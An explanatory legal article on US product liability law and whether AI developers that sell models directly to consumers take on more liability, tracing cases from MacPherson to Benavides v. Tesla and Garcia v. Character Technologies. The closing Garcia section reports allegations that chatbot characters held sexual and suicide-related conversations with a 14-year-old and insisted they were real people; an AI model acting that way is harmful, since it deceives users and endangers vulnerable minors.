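# Does selling AI models directly to consumers move product liability onto the developer?

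## How product liability runs along a chain of sellers

Product liability law makes commercial sellers responsible for harm that defective products cause. In the United States it is mostly state law, which judges built case by case and legislatures have since supplemented with statutes. A product usually passes through several sellers, such as a manufacturer, a distributor and a retailer, before it reaches a customer. Lawyers call these sellers the chain of distribution, and anyone the product injures can often sue any of them.

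AI developers, the firms that train AI models, supply some of their models to other companies, which build them into their own products. Developers also offer chatbots and agents directly to the public under their own names, which leaves no other firm to sue. Whether selling directly moves liability onto the developer depends on how much liability a manufacturer already carried when it sold through others. For ordinary goods, American courts settled most of that question between 1916 and 1964, in cases about cars and a woodworking machine.

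Those cases depend on the difference between negligence and strict liability. In negligence, the injured person has to show that the firm caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care, for example by skipping an inspection. Under strict liability, a firm can be liable even if it took reasonable care, as long as the injured person shows that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

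### The end of the privity rule

In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a carelessly made product could usually sue only the firm that had sold it to them, because the law required a direct contract between the two, called "privity". In the leading case, the English *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the driver of a mail coach that broke down sued the contractor responsible for its repair. He lost because the contractor's agreement was with the Postmaster-General, not with the driver. New York courts allowed an exception for inherently dangerous things. In *Thomas v. Winchester*, a medicine dealer who had sold a druggist belladonna, a poison, labeled as dandelion extract had to compensate the patient who took it.

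*MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, turned that exception into the general rule. Buick sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. A wheel with spokes of bad wood collapsed while he was in the car. Buick had not tested the wheel, which came from a reputable supplier that had already delivered 80,000 wheels without a failure of this sort. New York's highest court still held Buick liable in negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a maker owes care to people other than the buyer, even without a contract, if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made and the maker knows those people will use it without new tests. He pointed out that Buick's argument would require it to protect only the dealer, the one person who would almost certainly never use the car.

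Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. The car had been moving at eight miles an hour, and he thought a bad wheel was no more dangerous at that speed than on a horse-drawn carriage. Under the precedents, people injured by a defective carriage had no claim against a seller they had not bought from. Cardozo replied that Buick had designed the car to go fifty miles an hour. The majority left open whether a user could also sue the maker of the wheel.

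After *MacPherson*, a user could sue the manufacturer directly but still had to prove carelessness. The retailer was in some ways worse off, because it could be liable without being careless. In *Ryan v. Progressive Grocery Stores* (1931), also in Open Casebook, a customer's wife asked for a particular brand of bread, and the grocer gave her a sealed loaf with a pin baked into it. Although the grocer could not have found the pin, Cardozo held the grocer liable for breach of an implied warranty, a promise of ordinary quality that a statute added to the sale. The grocer could in turn bring the baker into the case if the baker was to blame.

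So at this stage, a manufacturer that sold directly to the user was liable on the warranty without proof of carelessness, but one that sold through a shop generally was not. Courts had begun to make exceptions for food.

### Strict liability for manufacturers

Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wanted to abolish that difference. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and the majority upheld the verdict in her favour by inferring negligence from the explosion. Traynor's separate opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook, reached the same result without relying on negligence. He argued that a manufacturer can anticipate some dangers that the public cannot, and can insure against the rest and spread the cost through its prices. An injured customer, by contrast, is in no position to contest evidence about what happens inside a factory.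 Traynor also saw no point in requiring two lawsuits if the customer could recover from the shop without proving fault and the shop could then recover from the maker.

Nineteen years later, the whole court joined Traynor's opinion in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). The case concerned a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe that William Greenman's wife had bought him for Christmas. Greenman was turning a piece of wood into a chalice when the wood flew out of the machine and struck him on the forehead. His experts blamed inadequate set screws, which let the machine's parts shift under normal vibration. The jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer.

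The manufacturer's best argument on appeal was that Greenman had waited ten and a half months to complain, while California's sales statute required a buyer to give notice of a broken warranty within a reasonable time. The court held that this rule did not suit an injured consumer suing a firm he had never dealt with. It also held that Greenman did not need a warranty at all. A manufacturer is strictly liable when it puts a product on the market, knowing that people will use it without checking for defects, and a defect injures someone. This liability belongs to tort, the law of civil wrongs, not contract, so a manufacturer could not set its limits by agreement, and the details of who had sold what to whom should not decide the case.

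In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, put a similar rule into section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, gives the text. Anyone who sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user is liable for the physical harm that results, on two conditions:

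- the seller is in the business of selling such products
- the product reaches the user without substantial change, as the seller expected it to

Under subsection (2) of section 402A, a seller remains liable even if it took all possible care, and even if the user bought nothing from it and had no contract with it. A manufacturer's liability under this section therefore does not depend on selling directly to the user.

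A Restatement does not bind courts, and Arnold recounts in *Rethinking Design Defect Law* that William Prosser drafted this one from only a small handful of recent cases. Nearly every state still adopted it quickly. Pushaw reports that the legal scholar George Priest attributes this to an agreement that had formed among leading legal thinkers on "enterprise liability", the theory that businesses should bear the accident costs of what they sell.

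### What makes a product defective

A seller is strictly liable for an injury involving its product only if the product was defective. The Institute's Third Restatement (1998), which CALI also reproduces, sorts defects into three kinds.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, as when one bottle in ten thousand explodes. A design defect is a danger in the intended design itself, so every unit has it. A failure to warn means that warnings or instructions are missing or inadequate. Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, illustrates the last two with earlier California cases about an earth-moving machine without rear-view mirrors and a telescope with poor instructions for attaching its sun filter.

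A court can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the unit with the plans, and claimants have to make that comparison. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), another case in CALI, the Supreme Court of Texas set aside a $215,380 verdict against Ford because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. The comparison cannot reveal a design defect, because the unit matches the plans and the complaint is about the plans themselves.

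*Barker* contains the best-known attempt to say what a court should ask instead. Ray Barker was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader, a machine something like a very large forklift. The load seemed to tip, Barker jumped clear, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts said that the loader needed stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts answered that the loader was not meant for steep ground and that seat belts would have slowed an operator's escape. Tobriner set out two tests for such disputes. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, which most courts call risk-utility, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The jury may consider

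- how grave and how likely the harm was
- whether a safer design was feasible, and at what cost
- what drawbacks the safer design would have had

A claimant in California can win on either test. Under the risk-benefit test, the claimant only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. By contrast, the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 82. Products Liability* requires the claimant in most design cases to prove that a safer alternative existed, that it was economically and technologically feasible, and that it would not have substantially impaired the product's usefulness.

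Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most courts now apply some form of risk-utility test to designs and a reasonableness test to warnings. This brings much of "strict" liability close to negligence. Tobriner maintained that a real difference remains because the jury uses hindsight to judge the product, not the manufacturer's conduct, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose. The difference is clearest for manufacturing defects, where neither care nor a good design is a defense.

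### Vandermark: the manufacturer and the dealer both answer

The jury in Greenman had cleared the retailer, so the California Supreme Court did not need to decide what a retailer owed. It took up that question a year later.

*Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (Traynor, 1964) concerned a new Ford that Chester Vandermark bought in October 1958 from Maywood Bell Ford, an authorised dealer. On an early trip the car dived to the right when he braked. He testified that he told the dealer about this when he took the car in for its regular service, but the dealer's records showed no complaint. About six weeks after the purchase, with some 1,500 miles on the car, it pulled to the right again on a freeway and hit a light post, seriously injuring Vandermark and his sister. An expert testified that a piston in the brake system had failed to retract fully, so the brakes stayed partly on and heated the brake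 fluid, which expanded until the brakes applied themselves. Dirt, a wrong-sized part, or bad assembly or adjustment could have caused this, but the crash had done too much damage for anyone to tell which.

Ford argued that nobody had shown the car to be defective when it left Ford's control. The argument had some force because the car had passed through two other dealers before it reached Maywood Bell, which removed the power steering unit before selling the car.

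The court rejected it because Ford did not send its dealers cars that were ready to drive away. Ford relied on them for the final inspections, corrections and adjustments, which Traynor treated as the last stage of manufacture. A manufacturer that hands part of the process to another firm keeps its duty to see that the finished car reaches the buyer free of dangerous defects. Vandermark therefore did not have to show which firm had caused the defect, only that it was in the car when the dealer delivered it. On this reasoning, the manufacturer was liable even for a defect that its dealer may have introduced.

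Maywood Bell had three arguments. It said that *Greenman* covered only manufacturers, and only when the injured person had not dealt with them. It relied on its contract with Vandermark, which limited its obligations to replacing defective parts for ninety days or 4,000 miles. And it said that neither Vandermark nor his sister had given it timely notice of a broken warranty. The court held the dealer strictly liable too, as part of the "overall producing and marketing enterprise", and gave these reasons:

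- The retailer may be the only firm in the chain that the injured person can realistically reach.
- It may do much to ensure that the product is safe, or be able to press the manufacturer to do so.
- The two firms deal with each other continually, and can adjust the cost of protecting customers between them.

Neither the contract nor any delay in giving notice affected the dealer's liability, because that liability came from tort law. The dealer was liable even though the court left standing the jury's finding that it had not been negligent. The court's reasons for holding the dealer liable are all reasons for adding the dealer as a second defendant. Ford was liable because it made the car, and its liability would have been the same if it had run the showroom itself.

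### How the firms divide the cost

When several firms are liable for the same injury, the traditional rule is joint and several liability, under which any one of them may have to pay the entire judgment (Warnick, 2026, *Product Liability and Safety*). If a court awards a user $1 million against a manufacturer and a retailer, the user can collect all of it from the retailer and leave the two firms to divide the cost between themselves.

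Sellers in the chain recover from one another through indemnity and contribution. A firm with a right to indemnity gets back everything it paid. A firm with a right to contribution gets back only what it paid beyond its own share, so a retailer that paid $1 million and was 30 percent responsible would recover $700,000. In California, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor, a retailer can normally claim complete indemnity for a manufacturing defect that it did not create and had little or no chance to discover. It cannot shift the whole loss if it was partly at fault or had its own duty to inspect. It also loses the claim if the manufacturer has already reached a good-faith settlement with the injured person.

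A Texas statute, chapter 82, requires a manufacturer to reimburse a seller for the damages, court costs and reasonable lawyers' fees of a product suit, except for loss caused by the seller's own negligence or other independent wrong. The Illinois Supreme Court said in *Peterson v. Lou Bachrodt Chevrolet Co.* (1975) that anyone in the business of selling the product may have to pay the victim, but the loss ordinarily falls on the party that created the risk. That party is usually the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is insolvent, a blameless retailer may have to bear the loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Products Liability Issues* (2005), a survey of the fifty states, found that some states had limited joint and several liability, which can leave the victim to bear an insolvent firm's share.

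### Sellers whom the law spares

Retailers would rather not be sued at all, even when they have a right to reimbursement. About half of the states protect them with innocent-seller laws, according to Law360. These laws typically give a retailer a defence if it did not make the product and was not itself negligent.

Under a 2003 Texas statute, a seller that did not manufacture the product is liable only if the claimant proves one of seven things. The claimant can prove that the seller helped design the product, altered it, installed it in something else, or controlled a warning that proved inadequate, and that harm followed. Alternatively, the claimant can prove that the seller made a false factual statement on which the claimant relied, that the seller knew of the defect, or that the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. Crowell & Moring's *COVID-19 Product Liability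 and the Innocent Seller* (2020) finds similar exceptions in most statutes of this kind.

Illinois has a simpler procedure. A retailer can ordinarily leave a strict liability case by certifying who made the product. Warnick notes that the exceptions to this rule now cover a large share of goods from online marketplaces, because the makers are often foreign firms that nobody can identify or serve with a lawsuit. A bill introduced in 2025 would end this option for retailers when foreign-made goods are sold online, but it has stalled.

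A manufacturer cannot always exploit these laws by setting up a separate company to sell its products. In the Congressional Research Service's survey, now two decades old, Idaho, Ohio and Washington withheld the protection if the manufacturer owned the seller or vice versa.

Other firms avoid strict liability because they were never in the chain. In *Peterson*, a used car struck two children, and their family sued the dealer that had sold it. They alleged that the brakes had missing and worn-out parts, but not that the faults dated from the factory or that the dealer had caused them. The Illinois Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability. The original chain had ended with the car's first sale to a consumer, and the court was unwilling to make a used-car dealer answer for defects that might have arisen under earlier owners. An Illinois appeals court reasoned similarly in *Keen v. Dominick's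 Finer Foods* (1977), a case in Open Casebook about a supermarket trolley that tipped over. The supermarket was a user of trolleys, like its customers, and had not put them on the market.

The innocent-seller statutes and the limits of the chain do not protect a firm that made a product with the defect already in it. A manufacturer is liable to the user of a defective product whether or not it dealt with that user. Buick, Yuba and Ford all sold through dealers, and none had a contract of sale with the injured person.

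## What changes when the manufacturer sells direct

A manufacturer that sells directly to users is also its own retailer. Its liability for a defective product stays the same, because it never depended on who sold the product. But a separate retailer does some work before the customer gets the product, and it sometimes pays part of a judgment. In a direct sale, the manufacturer has to do that work and pay that part.

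Selling direct adds liability if the manufacturer must pay for an injury it would not have been liable for had it sold through a shop. It only concentrates liability if the injured person could have sued the manufacturer for the whole loss either way, but no other firm now shares the cost. For ordinary goods, selling direct mostly concentrates liability.

### The retailer's work

A car dealer checks the car before delivery, explains the controls, hands over the manual and answers questions. A manufacturer that sells direct must do these jobs itself, through its staff or website, and any carelessness in doing them is its own.

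Selling direct changes little about a manufacturer's liability for inspection. Ford was already liable in *Vandermark* for final checks that it left to its dealers. Traynor applied the same reasoning to a manufacturer's suppliers. A carmaker cannot escape strict liability by tracing a defect to a part that another company made, and even under the older negligence rules it was liable for the carelessness of its suppliers and subcontractors.

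Retailers can also make mistakes unrelated to making the product. Suppose a sound ladder is labeled with a limit of 200 pounds, but a shop assistant tells a customer it will hold 300, and it collapses under him. The shop may be liable for the false statement. The manufacturer ordinarily is not, because the ladder had no defect and the assistant did not work for the manufacturer. Under the Texas statute on reimbursement, the manufacturer would not have to repay the shop either, since the shop's own negligence caused the loss. If the manufacturer had owned the shop, the assistant would have been its employee, and it would probably have had to pay. Selling direct therefore adds to the manufacturer's liability here, but only for mistakes that would otherwise have been the retailer's own.

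### A loss of $9 million

Suppose the product itself is defective and a user suffers injuries worth $9 million. Joint and several liability applies, and both the manufacturer and the retailer can afford to pay.

If the retailer is blameless, the user may still collect the $9 million from it, but the retailer then recovers all of it from the manufacturer through indemnity. The manufacturer pays $9 million, as it would have if it had sold the product itself.

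Now suppose the retailer was 20 percent at fault because it skipped a check that would have revealed the defect. Its share is $1.8 million, and the manufacturer's is $7.2 million. The user can collect the full $9 million from either firm, which can then recover the other's share through a claim for contribution. If the manufacturer had sold direct and skipped the same check, it would have paid the full $9 million with no one to share it. Direct sale therefore adds $1.8 million to the manufacturer's bill, an increase of a quarter. It gives the user no new claim, because the user could have demanded the full $9 million from the manufacturer in either case.

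The $1.8 million may also overstate the difference. A retailer that expects to pay for some injuries can ask for a larger margin on each sale, so the manufacturer may already have been covering part of that cost. A manufacturer that does the check itself might do it properly, which would prevent the accident and its cost.

The result is different if the manufacturer is insolvent and uninsured. If the chain includes a liable retailer, the user collects $9 million from the retailer, whose claim against the manufacturer is worthless. In a direct sale, the user has nobody else in the chain to sue and bears the loss.

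| Who finally bears the $9 million | Sold through a retailer | Sold direct |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer blameless | Manufacturer $9 million | Manufacturer $9 million |
| Retailer 20 percent at fault | Manufacturer $7.2 million, retailer $1.8 million | Manufacturer $9 million |
| Manufacturer insolvent | Retailer $9 million | Claimant $9 million |

The last row depends on state law. In a state that has limited joint and several liability, the retailer might owe only its own 20 percent. The claimant would then recover $1.8 million and lose $7.2 million, instead of losing all $9 million as in a direct sale. If a state's innocent-seller law lacks Texas's exception for insolvent manufacturers, a blameless retailer would pay nothing, and the claimant would lose the $9 million whether the manufacturer sold directly or through a retailer.

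As long as the manufacturer is solvent, selling direct costs it at most the share of liability the retailer would have borne. The claimant can lose more from not having a retailer to sue, but only if the manufacturer cannot pay.

### When a manufacturer can rely on someone else's warning

A manufacturer that sells direct can also lose a defence. Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who will use their products, but in some situations they can do so by warning a firm that deals with those people. In *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia Hamilton and Thomas Hamilton* (2012), the Supreme Court of Texas reviewed two of its earlier cases on this point.

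In *Alm v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1986), a cap flew off a soda bottle and hit a man in the eye. Alcoa had made the machine that fastened the caps, but an independent bottler owned and ran it. Alcoa did not sell the soda and had no practical way to reach the people who drank it. The court held that Alcoa could meet its duty to warn by showing that the bottler was properly trained and warned, knew the product, and was able to pass a warning on. The bottler's presence alone was not enough, and there was evidence that Alcoa's warning to the bottler had been inadequate.

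The other case, *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez* (2004), concerned flint that workers used for abrasive blasting. The court considered whether a supplier had to warn its customers' employees of dangers the employers already knew about. It said the answer depended on several factors, including the size of the risk, how reliably the employer would pass on information, and how heavy a burden direct warnings would impose. It ordered a new trial because nobody had produced evidence on whether suppliers' warnings could generally reach the workers.

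A manufacturer that sells to the user in person, or through an account on its own website, will find these arguments hard to make, because it knows how to reach the user and no other firm has taken on the job of warning them. But a sale without a shop can still involve an intermediary. In the flint case, the supplier's own customers were the intermediaries, because the people in danger worked for them.

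### The learned intermediary rule

Courts have given makers of prescription drugs the broadest defence of this type. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007) traces it to a 1948 New York decision that distinguished products sold directly to the public from products that require a doctor's prescription. Under the modern rule, a drug manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing doctor does not also have to warn the patient. The doctor is the "learned intermediary", who knows both the drug and the patient and must decide whether the drug suits the patient. If the warning to the doctor is inadequate or misleading, the manufacturer remains liable to the patient.

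The rule has never covered medicines that people buy without a prescription. In a 1974 case, Judge John Minor Wisdom wrote that a company selling drugs over the counter has to warn the buyer, while a company selling prescription drugs has to warn only the doctor. The Supreme Court of Texas later quoted the case with approval. By 2012 the highest courts of at least 35 states had adopted the rule in some form or cited it favourably.

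Courts have made exceptions where the doctor's judgment plays little part. A vaccine maker may have to warn people directly if they get vaccinated at a mass clinic, where no doctor weighs the risks for each person. Massachusetts requires direct warnings for oral contraceptives, partly because the patient often chooses the pill herself and may discuss it with a doctor only once a year. Oklahoma made an exception for products whose makers already had to warn patients under federal rules.

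### Drugs advertised to patients

*Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc.* (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 1999) is the nearest precedent for the idea that a manufacturer takes on a larger duty when it approaches consumers directly. The case concerned Norplant, a contraceptive made up of six small capsules that a doctor placed under the skin of a woman's upper arm. The plaintiffs said that from 1991 Wyeth had advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*, praising its convenience without mentioning that removal could cause pain and permanent scars. One study they cited found that a third of women had difficulty with removal and 40 percent had pain. The trial court dismissed their claims, holding that Wyeth owed its warnings to doctors.

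The Supreme Court of New Jersey reversed that decision by five votes to two. Justice Daniel O'Hern listed four reasons that lawyers had given for the learned intermediary rule:

- Courts did not want to come between doctor and patient.
- Doctors were in a better position to inform patients.
- Manufacturers had no effective way to reach patients.
- The risks were too complicated to explain to them.

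O'Hern thought that advertising to patients undermined all of these except possibly the last. Drug companies spent $1.3 billion on such advertising in 1998, so they could hardly say they couldn't reach patients. And a company that encourages people to ask for its drug by name is already involved in their dealings with their doctors. O'Hern concluded that a manufacturer that advertises a drug to patients must also warn them properly.

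The decision gave patients only limited help. A manufacturer that follows the Food and Drug Administration's rules on advertising, labels and warnings is presumed to have warned adequately, and O'Hern called compliance "virtually dispositive" unless the company had concealed something or failed to disclose harmful effects it learned of later. Patients must still prove that misinformation was a substantial factor in their injury. The doctor still has a separate duty to warn, and a manufacturer that has to pay can seek contribution or indemnity from a doctor who prescribed carelessly. In dissent, Justice Stewart Pollock argued that the court should not have made the change, because New Jersey's product-liability statute already measured drug warnings by what the prescribing doctor would know.

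Other courts mostly declined to follow *Perez*. According to the Supreme Court of Texas in 2012, only West Virginia's highest court had accepted the reasoning in *Perez*, and it went further and abandoned the learned intermediary rule. Courts applying the law of at least five other jurisdictions had refused to make an exception for advertising.

In the Texas case, Patricia Hamilton's doctor prescribed Remicade for her Crohn's disease, a chronic digestive illness. Centocor made the drug, which patients receive through a drip. During her first treatment, a nurse showed her a Centocor video about the drug. The video did not mention lupus-like syndrome, a rare side effect that causes joint pain and swelling, although Centocor's leaflet for doctors did. Hamilton said she developed the syndrome. A jury found for her and her husband, and the trial court awarded about $4.6 million. An appeals court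 upheld most of the award by creating an exception for advertising to patients.

In *Centocor*, the Supreme Court of Texas overturned the award. No advertisement had led Hamilton to ask for Remicade. She first heard of it when her husband saw a news item on CNN, and she saw the video only after her doctor had prescribed the drug and the infusion had begun. She also had no evidence that a different warning would have changed her doctors' decisions. When one of them told her in April 2003 that she might have the syndrome, she wanted to continue, and she kept taking Remicade for about six months after suing the company. The court rejected the exception on these facts but did not decide what would happen if a company deliberately gave patients misleading information. Its main reason was that patients cannot get a prescription drug without a doctor, however much a company advertises, and that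 would still apply in most cases.

*Perez* supports only a limited claim about direct sale, because the duty in that case arose from advertising. Wyeth sold Norplant through doctors but advertised it to patients. A company can advertise to consumers while selling only through shops, or sell direct with little advertising.

More importantly, Wyeth lost an exemption that most manufacturers never had. A toolmaker already has to warn the people who use its tools, even if a hardware shop sells them, so it takes on no new duty to warn when it stops selling through the shop. *Perez* put Wyeth in roughly the same position as the toolmaker, though somewhat better off because of the presumption for companies that follow federal rules. The case therefore added liability, but only up to the level that ordinary manufacturers already bear.

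Selling direct also changes what the two sides must prove about an inadequate warning. In a prescription drug case, the manufacturer can often win by showing that the doctor already knew of the risk or would have prescribed the drug anyway. Without a doctor, the court must decide whether the user would have acted differently if adequately warned. That is not always easier for the claimant to prove, since many people do not read warnings.

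### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla sells its cars to the public without independent dealers. George McGee bought one of its cars, a 2019 Model S, for a regular drive of about 100 miles between Boca Raton and Key Largo in Florida. It had Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention.

On April 25, 2019, McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane road when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. He had pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour and overrode Autopilot's limit of 45. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or apply its emergency brakes. It went through the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

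Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which of their claims a jury should hear in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). She dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car departed from Tesla's design. She also dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim, which required the plaintiffs to show that they had relied on something Tesla told them. The design defect and failure-to-warn claims went to trial.

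On design, the plaintiffs' experts said that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for and did too little to keep them attentive. McGee had set off so many attention warnings that Autopilot had locked him out 23 times in three months. He often got it back by stopping, putting the car in Park and driving on. Tesla had records of this but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use. Tesla replied that McGee alone had caused the crash, and McGee admitted that watching the road was his job. Bloom held that an accident can have more than one legal cause, and that a jury could find Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to rely on it too much.

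The warning claim concerns how Tesla provided the owner's manual, which is closer to a retailer's work. The manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla supplied it on the car's touchscreen, where an expert said it was hard to get to. McGee had not read it. In Florida that would usually defeat a claim based on a bad warning, but Bloom let this one proceed because a jury might decide that the way Tesla provided the manual was the reason he had not read it. She also found that the dashboard messages were closer to instructions than warnings, since they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without saying what could happen if they did not.

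Tesla also argued that it did not need to warn about a danger as obvious as not watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a crash, and that Tesla's statements about how well Autopilot drove could have made that danger less obvious. Whether McGee had heard those statements did not matter here, because the test was what a reasonable person would find obvious. In *Centocor*, by contrast, the patient's claim was weaker because no advertisement had influenced her.

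CBT News, a trade publication for car dealers, wrote that the case reinforced the need to explain driver-assistance features clearly when customers collect their cars. A dealer might have explained them to McGee, or explained them badly and borne some of the blame, but Tesla sold the car directly and had no dealer to share it. However, Bloom's reasons for sending the claims to trial did not depend on how Tesla had sold the car, and a carmaker with dealers could have faced the same claims about its software and manual. Neither victim had bought anything from Tesla, and Florida courts allow bystanders to sue over a failure to warn the user.

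In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It assessed the victims' losses at $129 million, which the law firm Hanson Bridgett breaks down as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant in the trial and would not pay his 67 percent, Reuters (2025) reported. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* says that he had already settled with the plaintiffs and that Tesla reportedly turned down a chance to settle for $60 million.

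Selling direct leaves a manufacturer with no retailer to share the loss, but it does not by itself add the user's share. Tesla sold direct, and the judgment still held it responsible for only its own part of the compensation, not the driver's part of about $86 million. Under traditional joint and several liability, a claimant might have been able to collect the driver's part from Tesla too, but that would have been because of the state's rule on sharing damages, which would have applied equally to a carmaker with dealers.

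Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside, arguing that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, and that Tesla had no duty to warn. Bloom refused in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation objected to punishing a company when the jury had put most of the blame on the driver (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia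 asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, this cut would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

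## Whether an AI model is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and chatbot developers dispute that their models are products. This question did not arise in the Tesla case, where nobody disputed that a car is a product. If a court agrees with the chatbot developers, an injured user has no strict product liability claim against any firm in the supply chain, however the developer sold the model, but can still sue for negligence.

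### The Restatement's definition

Section 402A of the Second Restatement does not define "product", and its commentary only gives examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. Section 19 of the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", which roughly means physical goods. Other things, such as buildings and electricity, also count if people distribute and use them in much the same way. Services do not count, even commercial ones. Judge Anne Conway quotes the section 19 definition in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product.

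An AI model is a large set of numbers stored on a computer, so a claimant will usually have to argue that it is like physical goods. That argument is easiest when a developer offers one standard app to anyone who wants it. A model that a developer adapts for a single hospital looks more like a service. Offering a model to the public therefore gives the claimant some evidence that it is a product, but another company's mass-market app built on the same model would too.

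The law treats services differently partly because a service provider usually does a particular job for a particular client. If an accountant makes a mistake, the client has to show that the accountant was careless, and there is no common design for a court to examine. Software is like a mass-produced good because every user gets the same program, but the firm may keep running and changing it, as with a service. The lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) say the older, prevailing theory is that software is not a product, and Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* says courts have traditionally been reluctant to call it one.

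Courts have lately been more willing to treat software as a product, depending on what the claim is about. In *Brookes v. Lyft Inc.* (2022), which Conway discusses, a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app itself, not any ideas it expressed.

### Books, games and charts

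That distinction comes from older cases about publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the book.

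The federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Putnam. It treated the physical book as a product, but not the ideas in it. A publisher might be strictly liable if the binding injured a reader, but not if the advice was wrong. The judges worried that people would be afraid to share ideas if they had to pay for every harmful mistake, however careful they had been. They also held that Putnam had no duty to check the book's accuracy, so the negligence claim failed too.

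Other courts have reasoned the same way about entertainment. Conway cites decisions that refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in *Dungeons & Dragons* materials and to a video game that a mother said had inspired a player to stab her son. In *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2002), a federal appeals court reached the same conclusion about games, films and internet material that had allegedly led a consumer to kill.

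In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit did suggest that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might count as a product, as aeronautical charts do. Earlier courts had held that the charts were products, and the Ninth Circuit explained that pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. It considered the mushroom book more like a book about how to use a compass.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a photograph of a mushroom, gets the answer that it is edible, and falls ill after eating it. The developer can argue that the harm came from information, as in *Winter*. The user can respond that the chatbot was a tool for identifying mushrooms and that it failed, like a bad chart. The user can add that Putnam only distributed another firm's book, whereas the developer built the system that wrote the answer. *Winter* gives some support to each side, and a court could reasonably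 rule for either.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies offered its app, Character A.I., to the public under its own name, through a website and the Apple and Google app stores. Users exchanged messages with chatbots called Characters, some based on celebrities or fictional people. Two former Google engineers had founded the company, and the suit also named Google, alleging that it supplied part of the product.

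Conway's order recounts what Megan Garcia alleged in her complaint. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to Characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He withdrew from his family, left the school basketball team and later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the Character he believed he loved, and died by suicide.

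Garcia's complaint was partly about what the Characters had said, including their remarks about sex and suicide. It was also about how the company had built the app:

- It did not confirm users' ages.
- It had no way to report a problem.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.
- Characters imitated human habits, such as stuttering and pausing to type, and many insisted that they were real people.

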